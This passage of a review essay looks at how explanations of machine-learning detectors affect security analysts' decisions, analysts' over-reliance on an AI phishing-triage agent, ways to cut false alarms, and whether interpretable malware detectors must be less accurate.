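Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions than written reasons, but they took longer and felt like more work. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

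Each style covers only 96 decisions, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 16 decisions. Every participant had an explanation throughout, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the last column "trust calibration", but it is a score on a trust scale, and the paper doesn't report trust separately for right and wrong recommendations.

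*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to examine for each network alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each possible type of event, without recommending one. With the assistant, thirteen people who were not SOC analysts improved their accuracy by 21.1% and took 24% less time. The suggestions may have caused most of the gain, so the results don't show how much SHAP contributed. The assistant also learned from simulated analysts, because the researchers had no suitable records of real ones.

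A tool can improve decisions without explaining any model. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, gave five junior analysts a four-stage checklist: whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, what was known about the machine, and what evidence showed an attack. Another five worked without it. The researchers compared 100 decisions from each group with the answers of a more senior analyst:

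| | With checklist | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 92% correct | 82% correct |
| Alerts worth escalating | 88.6% | 65.9% |
| Alerts not worth escalating | 94.6% | 94.6% |

The whole gain came from analysts catching more of the important alerts. They already recognised false alarms well, and the checklist did not improve this.

One analyst without the checklist dismissed an alert about a botnet (a network of infected computers) because the connection contained only ten packets. The analyst cited a minimum of 50, which the SOC associated with password-guessing attacks. Another analyst, who had the checklist, said alerts of a certain type were "never interesting for us" but escalated one after finding related evidence.

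Kersten and colleagues did not measure time. They put the first five recruits in the checklist group and the next five in the other, instead of assigning them at random. The checklist group also received extra training. The senior analyst who set the correct answers had helped write the checklist, which could have favoured the group that used it.

In the largest experiment, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the AI agent tested. One group worked without the agent. A second received emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but didn't know this. A third also saw the verdicts and could open a file with the agent's reasons.

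Bono reports that the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the system automatically closes every email the agent considers harmless and that the agent makes no mistakes. Under less favourable assumptions, analysts found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to closing emails automatically and 17% to the verdicts and reasons.

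When analysts reviewed the whole queue themselves, those who saw the agent's verdicts took about 50 minutes and those without the agent took about 57, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but they are consistent with its other figures only if they are minutes for all 25 emails.

| Study | Liking or trust | Correct decisions | Time |
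|---|---|---|---|
| Mink and colleagues | Opinion | Not measured | Not measured |
| Eriksson | Opinion | Not measured | Opinion |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | One survey reply | Only agreement with the model | Measured, but for four cases |
| Rajhans | Trust scale | Measured between styles of explanation | Measured between styles |
| Singh and colleagues | Not the main test | Measured, with non-experts | Measured, with non-experts |
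| Bono | Not measured | Measured for verdict and reason together | Measured for verdict and reason together |

### When the AI wrongly clears an attack

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice. The agent judged all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For example, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email disguised as a Microsoft 365 message to "harmless" and attached the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The analysts knew that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

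| Agent's verdict | Measure | Saw verdict and could read reason | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correct | Analyst also said harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious, correct | Analyst also said malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. However, they did defer to its "harmless" verdicts, which prevented many false alarms but almost tripled the share of attacks they missed among those the agent had wrongly cleared.

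To see how these effects combine, suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, which is the 5% error rate the analysts were told to expect. Applying the percentages above gives:

| Who decides | False alarms | Missed attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the agent | about 330 | about 9 | 66% |
| Analyst who sees the agent's verdict | about 130 | 23 | 84% |
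| Agent closes everything it clears | 0 | 50 | 95% |

Accuracy rises with every step, but so does the number of missed attacks. A study that reported only accuracy or false alarms would make the last option look best.

Bono recommends automatic closing, partly because analysts usually agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts. But analysts who saw wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks, and automatic closing would miss all of them. Leaving aside the time analysts spend, automatic closing is the best option only if a missed attack is less harmful than about five false alarms. If it is as harmful as about five to 14, it is better for analysts to review the emails with the verdict visible, and above 14 it is better to hide the verdict. Few organisations would consider a successful break-in only as harmful as 14 unnecessary investigations, although a missed email does not always lead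 to a break-in.

The experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed to over-reliance, because no group received a verdict without a reason, and some analysts may not have opened the separate file that contained it. The experiment also used phishing emails, so the percentages could be quite different for EDR alerts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside the security field in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

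According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI in general, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. For the deployment script, the explanation "the update matches an approved change" would be easy to check if the alert linked to the approval. Without the link, an analyst in a hurry might believe it without checking.

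Another remedy is to ask people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying advice can have the opposite effect, particularly on experienced analysts, who may then ignore good advice. It also loses much of the time the AI saves, since the analyst has to investigate before seeing its verdict. A SOC could limit the lost time by doing this only for a random sample of alerts, including some that the AI would close. Comparing the analyst's first and final verdicts with the confirmed cause would show how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

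## How does an explanation become a change that reduces false alarms?

The administrator's deployment script will trigger an alert at every update until someone changes the detector, its training data or the script. An explanation can suggest which change to make, but an engineer has to measure separately whether the change also makes the detector miss attacks.

### From a group of alerts to a tested change

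A single false alarm may be a coincidence, so it's safer to start with several that look alike. An engineer could proceed in six steps:

1. Group confirmed false alarms that have similar explanations, meaning that the same features raised the score. All the explanations must use the same method and baseline, or identical alerts could end up in different groups.
2. Find the shared cause. The engineer changes the suspected feature and scores the item again to check that the model uses it, then finds out why the activity was legitimate.
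3. Choose a repair that matches the cause.
4. Replay the repair on past data, counting both the false alarms it removes and the attacks it loses.
5. Run the repair on live alerts without letting it act. The system records which alerts the repair would have removed, but analysts still receive all of them.
6. Release the repair with an owner and an expiry date. The owner regularly checks a sample of the removed alerts and decides whether to renew the repair.

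Grouping alerts makes reviewing them more manageable, but it doesn't prevent any. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tests Nodlink, a detector that looks for suspicious processes in provenance graphs. In one test, Nodlink had a false-positive rate of 18.5%, or 39,830 false positives. An algorithm that groups closely linked processes produced about one group for every three false positives. At that ratio, an engineer would still have about 13,000 groups to review.

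The second step needs facts from outside the model because analysts often dismiss a false alarm correctly but for the wrong reason. For the deployment script, the engineer needs the update's approval record as well as the SHAP values.

For the replay, Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date, for example by designing a filter on the first 70% and testing it on the rest. A random split could put nearly identical alerts from the same software update on both sides, which would make the filter look better than it is. They also recommend comparing filters at the same miss rate, because any filter can shorten the queue by discarding more attacks.

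Past data may contain few real attacks, so the engineer may need to add simulated ones. Canale suggests running these every night as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The main results for a newly generated simulation all stayed within three standard deviations of their earlier values, so a larger change would be worth investigating.

Suppression rules need an expiry date because people add them under pressure and then forget them. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts and warn that it creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. If a company replaces its deployment tool, an exclusion written for the old tool no longer prevents any false alarms but can still hide an attack.

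### Which repair fits which cause?

Similar explanations can have different causes. If "unsigned" tops every explanation in a group, the company may have forgotten to sign its own software, or the model may have seen too few harmless unsigned programs in training. The fix is to sign the software in the first case and to add more such programs to the training data in the second.

| What the false alarms share | Repair | Main risk |
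|---|---|---|
| An approved tool does work that resembles an attack | Exclude that tool's known activity | An intruder uses the same tool |
| A rule matches more than its writers intended | Change the rule | The new rule misses variants of the attack |
| The company's own software is unsigned | Sign the software | An intruder steals the certificate |
| The training labels are wrong | Correct the labels and retrain | Reviewers change labels just to agree with the model |
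| A feature has nothing to do with malice | Drop the feature | The model finds another shortcut |
| The training data lacks a type of harmless program | Add examples of it | The new examples include undetected malware |
| Normal activity has changed | Retrain on recent data | The model learns an intruder's activity as normal |
| Too many harmless items score just above the threshold | Raise the threshold | Attacks with similar scores disappear too |
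| Feature values are missing or impossible | Fix the data collection | Other errors remain |

Signing the deployment script changes only that script's score, while raising the threshold affects every type of alert. A threshold that works on past data may also fail later. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies to allow ten false positives a day, then applied them to seven others. The averages were between 8.7 and 11.0 false positives a day, but each of the better pipelines exceeded the limit in two to four companies.

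Sometimes the best fix is to give the detector information it lacks. Canale built a detector for unusually large database reads and data transfers, which can be signs of theft. One version compared each volume with the usual volume across the whole day. It found 24 of 39 attacks and raised ten false alarms, all during nightly backups. A second version, which used the usual volume at the same hour instead, found 29 attacks and raised no false alarms.

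Excluding the backup period would also have removed the ten false alarms, but it would have hidden any theft during those hours. Canale wrote both versions after seeing that the earlier detectors missed these attacks, so the result shows how well a targeted repair worked but doesn't establish how it would handle new types of theft.

### Two models with a suspicious accuracy of 100%

Gwak and colleagues used explanations to find problems in their training data. They recorded programs' activity with Event Tracing for Windows, the system's built-in logging tool, and counted how often each type of process, file, registry and network event occurred. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each program from these counts.

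Their first dataset contained 700 malicious programs, which they ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a fake network, and 699 harmless samples, including Word, PowerPoint and Chrome, from ordinary Windows 10 machines. The model classified every test program correctly.

TreeSHAP showed that the model relied mostly on counts of file and registry events. In the explanations for individual harmless programs, these counts were all zero, which can't be right for programs like Word that constantly open files. The logging system produced events faster than the researchers' software could save them, so new events overwrote old ones, and the model learned to recognise incomplete logs. On a machine with complete logs, it might well have flagged harmless programs just for opening files.

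The researchers sent the logs to a database instead of the disk and recorded only the program under test and processes that started after it. They then collected the harmless logs again. Some events were still lost, but the new model reached an accuracy of 99.6% with 11 of its 71 features. None of the 11 came from the network log, so a detector could stop collecting that log and lose fewer of the other events.

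The 99.6% may still be too optimistic, because the paper describes new logs only for the harmless programs. If the malware logs still came from a virtual machine and the harmless ones from physical machines, the model could have learned some of the differences between the machines.

That problem did occur in the second dataset, which contained 148 harmless and 148 malicious PowerShell scripts. The first model again reached 100%. TreeSHAP identified four file operations as the most important features, and their average counts differed greatly between the two classes. The researchers collected the logs again, first with both classes on the same machine and then with both on several machines. Most of the difference disappeared:

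| Operation | Harmless, at first | Malicious, at first | Harmless, corrected | Malicious, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read extra file attributes ("queryea") | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Send file-system requests ("fsctl") | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Query file security | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Create file names | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

Accuracy fell to 85%, but this was progress because the earlier result had depended on where the scripts ran. If the error rate is the same for both classes, though, the corrected model flags about 15% of harmless scripts, which is far too many for a SOC.

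Gwak and colleagues also found doubtful labels by examining explanations of wrong verdicts. One script labelled malicious only printed the sentence "My voice is my passport, verify me." Another deleted the computer's event logs, which attackers do to hide their tracks but administrators also do to free up space. They removed such scripts from the training data.

Removing the first script is easy to justify. The second is ambiguous, and removing such examples leaves the model with less training data for classifying similar scripts. Removing examples that a model gets wrong can also raise its measured accuracy without improving the model. A reviewer could avoid this by checking the labels without seeing the model's verdicts and including some examples that the model got right.

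Gwak and colleagues report accuracy on their collected samples, but they don't give a separate false-positive rate or test on live alerts. The two doubtful scripts were supposed attacks that the model had classified as harmless, so they weren't false alarms. The study also doesn't compare TreeSHAP with a simpler check. The researchers acknowledge that other tools could find some of the same problems, although less efficiently in large datasets. For example, a table of average counts for each class would have shown the zeros immediately.

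### An impossible number in a network detector

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured false alarms before and after a repair. The paper examined Kitsune, a network detector trained only on normal traffic. Kitsune calculates more than 100 statistics for each packet and tries to reproduce them with a neural network. If the reproduction is poor, Kitsune treats the packet as an anomaly.

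DeepAID explains an anomaly by searching for a similar input that differs in only a few features and that the detector would accept as normal. Those differences are the explanation, much like a counterfactual.

Some of Kitsune's false alarms had extremely large reproduction errors. DeepAID traced one of them to five features that describe how packet sizes in the two directions of a connection vary together. Their values were around 10²⁸, while the normal comparison had values of 1 or 10. Two of the five were correlation coefficients, which can't be greater than 1. Kitsune's developers had used an approximate calculation, so Han and colleagues replaced it with an exact one. On traffic from Mirai, a network of infected devices, the results were:

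| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1,556 | 79 | −94.9% |
| True positives | 66,597 | 66,476 | −0.2% |

The explanation pointed directly to a faulty calculation, and fixing it removed nearly all the false alarms. But a simple check for correlation coefficients above 1 would have found the fault without an explanation method. The test also used recorded network traffic instead of EDR alerts from a working SOC.

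### How wide should an exclusion be?

In many false alarms, the data is correct. The deployment script really is unsigned, encoded and rare, so an engineer may decide to exclude it and must then choose which features the exclusion should cover.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) faced a similar choice in *xNIDS* when they turned explanations of network alerts into firewall rules. If an explanation identifies an address, a protocol and a port as important, a rule that blocks the whole protocol will stop the attack along with a lot of legitimate traffic. A rule that matches one specific connection is safer, but the attack may continue through another connection. An exclusion has the opposite risks, because it hides attacks if it is too broad and won't stop the next false alarm if it is too narrow.

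xNIDS also considers earlier traffic. It repeatedly doubles or halves the number of earlier packets it looks at, searching for a small number that gives nearly the same score as the full history. It then removes packets from hosts or protocols that make little difference. An exclusion may need earlier events too, since an encoded command is much less suspicious when the company's deployment tool started it.

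Wei and colleagues generated rules for four defence tools, including the Linux firewall iptables. These rules block attacks rather than suppress false alarms, but the researchers also used explanations to investigate detection errors.

Suppose a detector raises 600 alerts about encoded PowerShell commands in a month, and 12 of them are attacks. An engineer considers two exclusions. The broad one covers every encoded command from an administrator's account. The narrow one also requires that the deployment tool started the command and that the script is identical to an approved version.

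| | False alarms removed | Attacks removed | Alerts left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0 | 0 | 600 | 2.0% | 100% |
| Broad exclusion | 500 | 9 | 91 | 3.3% | 25% |
| Narrow exclusion | 450 | 0 | 150 | 8.0% | 100% |

Recall here is the share of the 12 attacks that still raise an alert. The broad exclusion removes more false alarms and improves precision from 2.0% to 3.3%, but nine of the 12 attacks no longer raise an alert.

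The narrow exclusion isn't proven safe either. Suppose each alert it removes has a probability *p* of being an attack. The probability of finding no attacks among 450 such alerts is (1 − *p*)^450. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / 450 = 0.67%.

At 95% confidence, the true attack rate among excluded alerts could be as high as about 0.67%, which would mean about three attacks in the next 450. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 excluded alerts without an attack.

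The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent, which they aren't if one deployment produced most of them. It also assumes that the engineer didn't use the same 450 alerts to design the exclusion. Anyone can add conditions to an exclusion until it matches no known attack, so finding zero attacks among those alerts proves very little. The engineer should repeat the count on later alerts.

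Attackers may also adapt to a fixed filter. Oliver and colleagues warn that they can avoid raising an alert by using the behaviour it suppresses. An intruder who takes over the deployment tool and gets a malicious script approved would meet every condition of the narrow exclusion. Analysts can't estimate from past alerts how likely this is.

### Carbon Filter groups alerts by command line

Carbon Filter, a system by Oliver and colleagues, groups EDR alerts without using explanations. It converts the command line that started the process behind each alert into a short code called a digest, which is designed to be similar for similar command lines. It then groups alerts whose digests are close together.

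They used one month of alerts from Carbon Black's customers to build the groups:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 102 million |
| Different command lines | 33 million |
| Different digests | 763,000 |
| Groups | 16,299 |

Just 1,638 groups contained 54.5% of the alerts. If most large groups consist of false alarms, as Oliver and colleagues expect, an engineer could deal with many of these alarms by understanding relatively few command lines.

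For each group of alerts, Carbon Filter records the usual values of 28 features, including the user name, the file path, the digital signature and the program's reputation. It treats a new alert as false only if all 28 fit the group, so a familiar command line isn't enough. If an intruder copied a familiar command but ran it from an unusual folder, Carbon Filter would not automatically dismiss the alert.

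Each group of alerts in Carbon Filter works much like a narrow exclusion that an analyst can withdraw. If an analyst finds an attack in a group, Carbon Filter marks the group as contaminated and stops using it to dismiss alerts. It scores those alerts, and any that don't belong to a group, based on how rare the command line and parent process are over seven days on the same machine, within the organisation and across all customers.

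Two teams of experts supplied labelled alerts for the tests. One team writes detection rules, and the other investigates alerts for customers.

| | Rule writers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled attack alerts in the test | 32 | 88 |
| Labelled false alerts in the test | 2,218 | 2,734 |
| False alerts removed | 82.5% | 84% |
| Attack alerts removed | 0% | 5.7% |

The percentages come from a larger dataset that Oliver and colleagues made by duplicating labelled alerts. Attacks were too common among the original labels, so they used duplication to bring the mix closer to what customers see. In the investigators' data, the 88 attack alerts became 1,003, but the copies add no new evidence about attacks. By the same reasoning as for the exclusion, losing none of 32 different attack alerts is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 9%.

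According to the paper's introduction, Carbon Filter misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious alerts, but the rate in the detailed results is 5.7%. The lower figure is probably the share of removed alerts that were attacks, because that share was 0.08% (58 of 68,381) in the investigators' data. A SOC needs the 5.7% figure to estimate how many attack alerts it would lose.

In the Carbon Filter study, attacks' share of the alert queue rose from 1.2% to 6.8%. This is a large improvement, and Broadcom already runs Carbon Filter in production, but the results come from labelled samples, not from a comparison of customers' queues before and after they adopted it. The results also show that a SOC can remove many false alarms from an EDR queue without explaining a model, at least when a rule raised the alert and the command line shows what happened.

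### What tuned rules miss

Canale tested exclusions for hand-written rules in the simulated company. For 12 hours, the system learned which rules fired during harmless activity and which person, machine or service each one concerned. It then suppressed alerts for those combinations. For example, it might ignore a rule about production access for one engineer but keep it for everyone else.

| | False positives a day | Recall |
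|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 4,310 | 69% |
| Rules with exclusions | 62 | 60% |

The exclusions removed more than 98% of the false positives but lowered recall by nine percentage points. At the simulator's unusually high rate of about 35 attacks a day, the detector would miss roughly three more attacks a day.

The simulator also provides certainty that a SOC lacks about which activity is harmless. In a real company, an intruder could already be active during the learning period, and the system could then create an exclusion for the intruder's behaviour.

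Canale wrote the rules and set the exclusions with 16 types of attack in mind, and added ten other types later. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of the earlier types but only 22% of the later types. Canale doesn't report how the original rules performed on each set, so it's unclear how much of the difference the exclusions caused.

The overall results still allow a rough estimate. Exclusions can only remove alerts, so they can't improve recall on either set. About 40% of the attacks belonged to the later types. Even if the entire loss of nine points fell on those attacks, the original rules would have found at most

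22% + 9% / 0.4 ≈ 45%

of them. The exclusions can therefore explain no more than about 23 points of the 63-point difference. Most of it must come from the rules themselves, which Canale hadn't designed for the later attacks.

A change may cause the detector to miss new attacks even if it still catches every known attack in the replay. The detector may also already be much weaker against new attacks than its past results suggest. An engineer can test for this by setting aside some types of attack while designing an exclusion and using them only in the replay.

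### How much of the improvement comes from the explanation?

Canale's exclusions and Carbon Filter both removed most false positives without using explanations of a model. Explanations would justify the extra work only if they led to better fixes than an engineer could find from the raw alerts and the same background information.

Han and colleagues came closest to testing whether explanations can reduce false alarms. They retrained Kitsune on some of its false alarms, which they chose either at random or with DeepAID's explanations. They used the explanations to find alarms that looked like neither known attacks nor the data Kitsune classified as normal. Retraining on 30% of the samples, chosen with DeepAID, removed more false alarms than retraining on 60%, chosen at random.

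Both versions involved retraining, so the difference came from the choice of samples. But random choice is a weak baseline. A simpler method, such as choosing the highest-scoring alarms or one from each group of similar alarms, might have done just as well. Software also made the selection, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a person reads the explanations.

Han and colleagues also tested a way to store an analyst's judgement of an explanation. Their tool, Distiller, turns each explanation into a sequence of features and value ranges, in order of importance. An analyst labels the sequence, for example as "scanning" or "normal", and Distiller calculates how well later anomalies match it. In one example, a new anomaly that shares one of three features with a stored one scores 0.33. Partial matching lets a label cover similar cases that an exact rule would miss, but Distiller could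 also match an attack to a "normal" label if the attack partly resembles a false alarm.

In a test with five types of attack, Han and colleagues labelled ten false alarms as normal. Kitsune's false-positive rate fell from 8.2% to zero, and its recall rose from 97.6% to 100%. With ten types of attack, the false-positive rate was 0.02% with five features per explanation and 2.2% with 15. Longer explanations are more likely to share a feature with an explanation that has a different label.

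The ten labels probably don't account for all of the improvement. Han and colleagues used the same data as in an earlier test, where Distiller also received 200 labelled examples of each type of attack. An ordinary neural network used for comparison had a false-positive rate of 0.26% with five types of attack, so labelled examples alone can help a great deal. With ten types, its rate was 33%, so Distiller did have an advantage there. The researchers took the labels from the datasets because they considered human feedback too subjective for a fair test. It is unknown how well Distiller would work with the mistaken reasons that analysts sometimes give.

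Canale provides a cleaner comparison of detection with and without background information. In three simulated companies, the tuned rules raised 67 false positives a day when they could check who was on call, and 76 when they could not. A list of device owners made a bigger difference to the system that adds up risk signals. Without the list, false positives rose from 31 to 51 a day, because the system treated a person and that person's laptop as separate entities. Recall barely changed in either case.

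If explanations for false alarms repeatedly listed "access at an unusual hour" as the top reason, an engineer could discover that the detector lacks the on-call schedule. Once the schedule is added, the detector can avoid those false alarms without the explanations. A fair test of whether explanations help would give two groups of engineers the same false alarms and background information, but give explanations to only one group. Researchers could then run both groups' fixes on later data and compare how many false alarms they removed and how many additional attacks they caused the detector to miss.

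## Must an interpretable detector be less accurate?

An interpretable model's structure shows how it reaches a score. If the detector were such a model, an engineer could read it and see that it lacks the on-call schedule, without collecting explanations of its false alarms. Many researchers assume that an interpretable model must miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than an opaque one.

### Rudin's case for readable models

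Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. Such data comes in tables whose columns stand for something a person understands, such as age or the number of past arrests. Rudin argues that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better on this data than much simpler models.

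The main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin suggests why an interpretable model might often be as accurate as a black box model. A dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is interpretable. Rudin presents this as a theory that has not been proved for every field.

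Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Gwak and colleagues similarly discovered that their logs were incomplete, but by applying TreeSHAP to an opaque model.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations themselves. A simple copy that matched a model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, but a copy that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. TreeSHAP doesn't make a rough copy of this kind, but its values still don't show how far the score would fall if the administrator signed the deployment script.

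### What a short model might miss

In the data an EDR product analyzes, a program is a long string of bytes, a command line is text, and an intrusion is a chain of events. Much of this data doesn't come in a table with meaningful columns. A short rule can use a pattern only if someone has already turned it into a feature, while a neural network can learn patterns that nobody has defined. Bhusal and colleagues make this argument about system logs, where they say complex models often outperform simpler ones.

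Attackers also adapt. An intruder can rewrite a command in many ways that all do the same thing, whereas a defendant can't change their age to escape a rule.

But graphs don't always require an opaque model. NoDoze and RapSheet both score chains of events with arithmetic that an analyst could repeat by hand. Someone had to decide in advance what to count, though, and those choices limit what the systems can find.

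### Rule lists, trees and additive models

A rule list is a series of conditions that the reader checks from the top until one fits. If the alert threshold for the deployment script were 0.50, this list would give the same verdict as the invented model for all eight combinations of features:

1. If the command is encoded and the script is unsigned, raise an alert.
2. Otherwise, if the command is encoded and the script is rare, raise an alert.
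3. Otherwise, don't raise an alert.

A shallow decision tree could reach the same verdicts by testing up to three conditions in order: whether the command is encoded, whether the script is unsigned, and whether it is rare. Either version is easy to check, but both treat scores of 0.55 and 0.90 alike, so an operator can't use them to rank scripts by how suspicious they are.

The program that produced Rudin's three rules, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

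share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. If 20 of a million items are attacks, a rule that caught all 20 with no false alarms would reduce the error by only 0.002 points, so the best list would contain no rules. To use this goal for EDR, the developer would have to give missed attacks much more weight or train on data with a larger share of attacks.

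A generalised additive model keeps a graded score. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) gives the basic formula, to which many versions add terms for pairs of features:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each *f*ⱼ is a learned curve or table that turns one feature into a contribution. The function *g* sets the scale, usually log-odds for a yes-or-no verdict. If *g* leaves the score unchanged, the model of the deployment script fits this formula exactly:

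| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.05 |
| Unsigned | 0.10 |
| Encoded | 0.30 |
| Rare | 0.05 |
| Unsigned and encoded | 0.15 |
| Unsigned and rare | 0.10 |
| Encoded and rare | 0.15 |
| **Score** | **0.90** |

If the administrator signs the script, the three terms that include "unsigned" disappear and the score falls to 0.55. The analyst can work this out from the table without running the model again.

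If all eight combinations count equally, the best model without the pairs gives the script a score of 0.80, which is just too low to raise an alert at the original threshold.

The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is a widely used model of this type. It fits a small tree to one feature, fits a tree on the next feature to the remaining error, and cycles through all the features many times in very small steps. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that XGBoost also adds up trees, but its functions take several features at once, which makes them hard to separate. The paper cites a 2023 test in which the two models performed comparably, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also says explainable boosting is about as accurate as XGBoost. However, credit records are much closer to Rudin's examples than to EDR telemetry.

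An additive formula is also readable only if its terms are. *Large-Scale Static Malware Detection Using Classical Machine Learning Models* (Fauzan, Pinandita and Utomo, 2026) used 2,381 features from each Windows file, which could form 2.8 million pairs. Many of the features are hashed, meaning software has compressed a long list of names into a fixed set of numbers, so nobody can inspect them individually. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was therefore still hard to read, and in the paper's test it was clearly less accurate than a random forest, which reached 96.74% accuracy.

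### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

On a day with 20 attacks among a million items, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.998% accurate. A useful comparison therefore measures how many attacks each model finds at the same false-positive rate, set at a level the SOC can handle.

In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) show how misleading accuracy can be. They tested detectors for Windows command lines on validation data with about 15 harmless commands for every malicious one. Labeling every command harmless would have been about 94% accurate, and one published detector, LOLWTC, scored 93.83%.

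The researchers then used 50 malicious commands from reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, and 50 harmless commands that used the same programs:

| Model | Accuracy, validation | Malicious commands found | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 98.72% | 50% | 10% |
| BERT, a language model | 99.29% | 58% | 10% |
| The researchers' combined model | 99.43% | 94% | 10% |

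All three models flagged the same share of harmless commands, but the most complicated one found almost twice as many malicious commands as the simplest. The false-positive rates for the first two models can be calculated from their overall accuracy on the 100 commands.

Encoding or splitting up a command leaves fragments that are of little use to a model that processes words, so the combined model also processes individual characters. Removing the character-level part lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, which is good evidence for the reply to Rudin.

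Preparing the data better might close some of the gap. PowerPeeler, a system that specialises in disguised PowerShell commands, was 81% accurate on the same 100 commands, compared with 74% for BERT. A readable model could also do better if it received decoded commands instead of the disguised text. In any case, a false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for a SOC, and 50 harmless commands are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%.

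### Windows files: better features, but not a readable winner

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 detectors trained on the same 600,000 or so Windows files. For six of them, including the three in the table below, the researchers set the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1%. The other 24 decide by a majority vote over altered copies or pieces of each file, so their false-positive rates weren't fixed. The winner was a large collection of boosted trees that used hand-built features, such as header fields and imported functions. These are its results beside two networks that read raw bytes:

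| | Boosted trees | BBDnn | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on files from the training period | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| F1 on files from 2019 to 2022 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Resistance to altered malware (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Approximate seconds per file | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The training files dated from 2017 or earlier, so the second row measures how well each detector works on files newer than its training data. The times are the benchmark's speed scores converted back into seconds.

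Classifying raw bytes therefore doesn't necessarily require a model that reads them directly. Canale's structural model had a similar advantage over MalConv on files from an unfamiliar toolchain. Both results support Rudin's emphasis on meaningful features, but a person can't read either winning model from start to finish.

Results for more readable models are harder to compare. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* tests a neural network that produces logical rules, such as "has a high-entropy section and no signature". With 1,000 features, the network was 92.3% accurate, close to the 93.6% the paper lists for boosted trees. But the latter figure comes from another study, in which boosted trees had a false-positive rate of about 6%. *EMBER* (2018), the original paper on the same dataset, reports much better results for boosted trees, with a recall of 98.2%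 at a false-positive rate below 1%.

de Mello, Lemos and Simoni, in *Explainable Boosting Classifier for Malware Detection and Local Explanation*, trained an explainable boosting model on 20,000 files and tested it on newer ones. Its accuracy was 97%, which sounds excellent, but it flagged 3% of the harmless files. *EMBER2024* (2025) provides a more recent result for boosted trees:

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per million harmless files |
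|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 2018 | 93.0% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Boosted trees, 2025 | 94.5% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Explainable boosting | 98% | 3% | 30,000 |
| Logic network, 1,000 features | 91.2% | 6.5% | 65,000 |
| Logic network, 10 features | 84.8% | 24.5% | 245,000 |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The logic network clearly lost accuracy when it had only ten features, which is also when its rules would be easiest to read. The explainable boosting model had a recall of 98% at a false-positive rate of 3%. It might do well at a stricter threshold, but we can't infer its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from that result.

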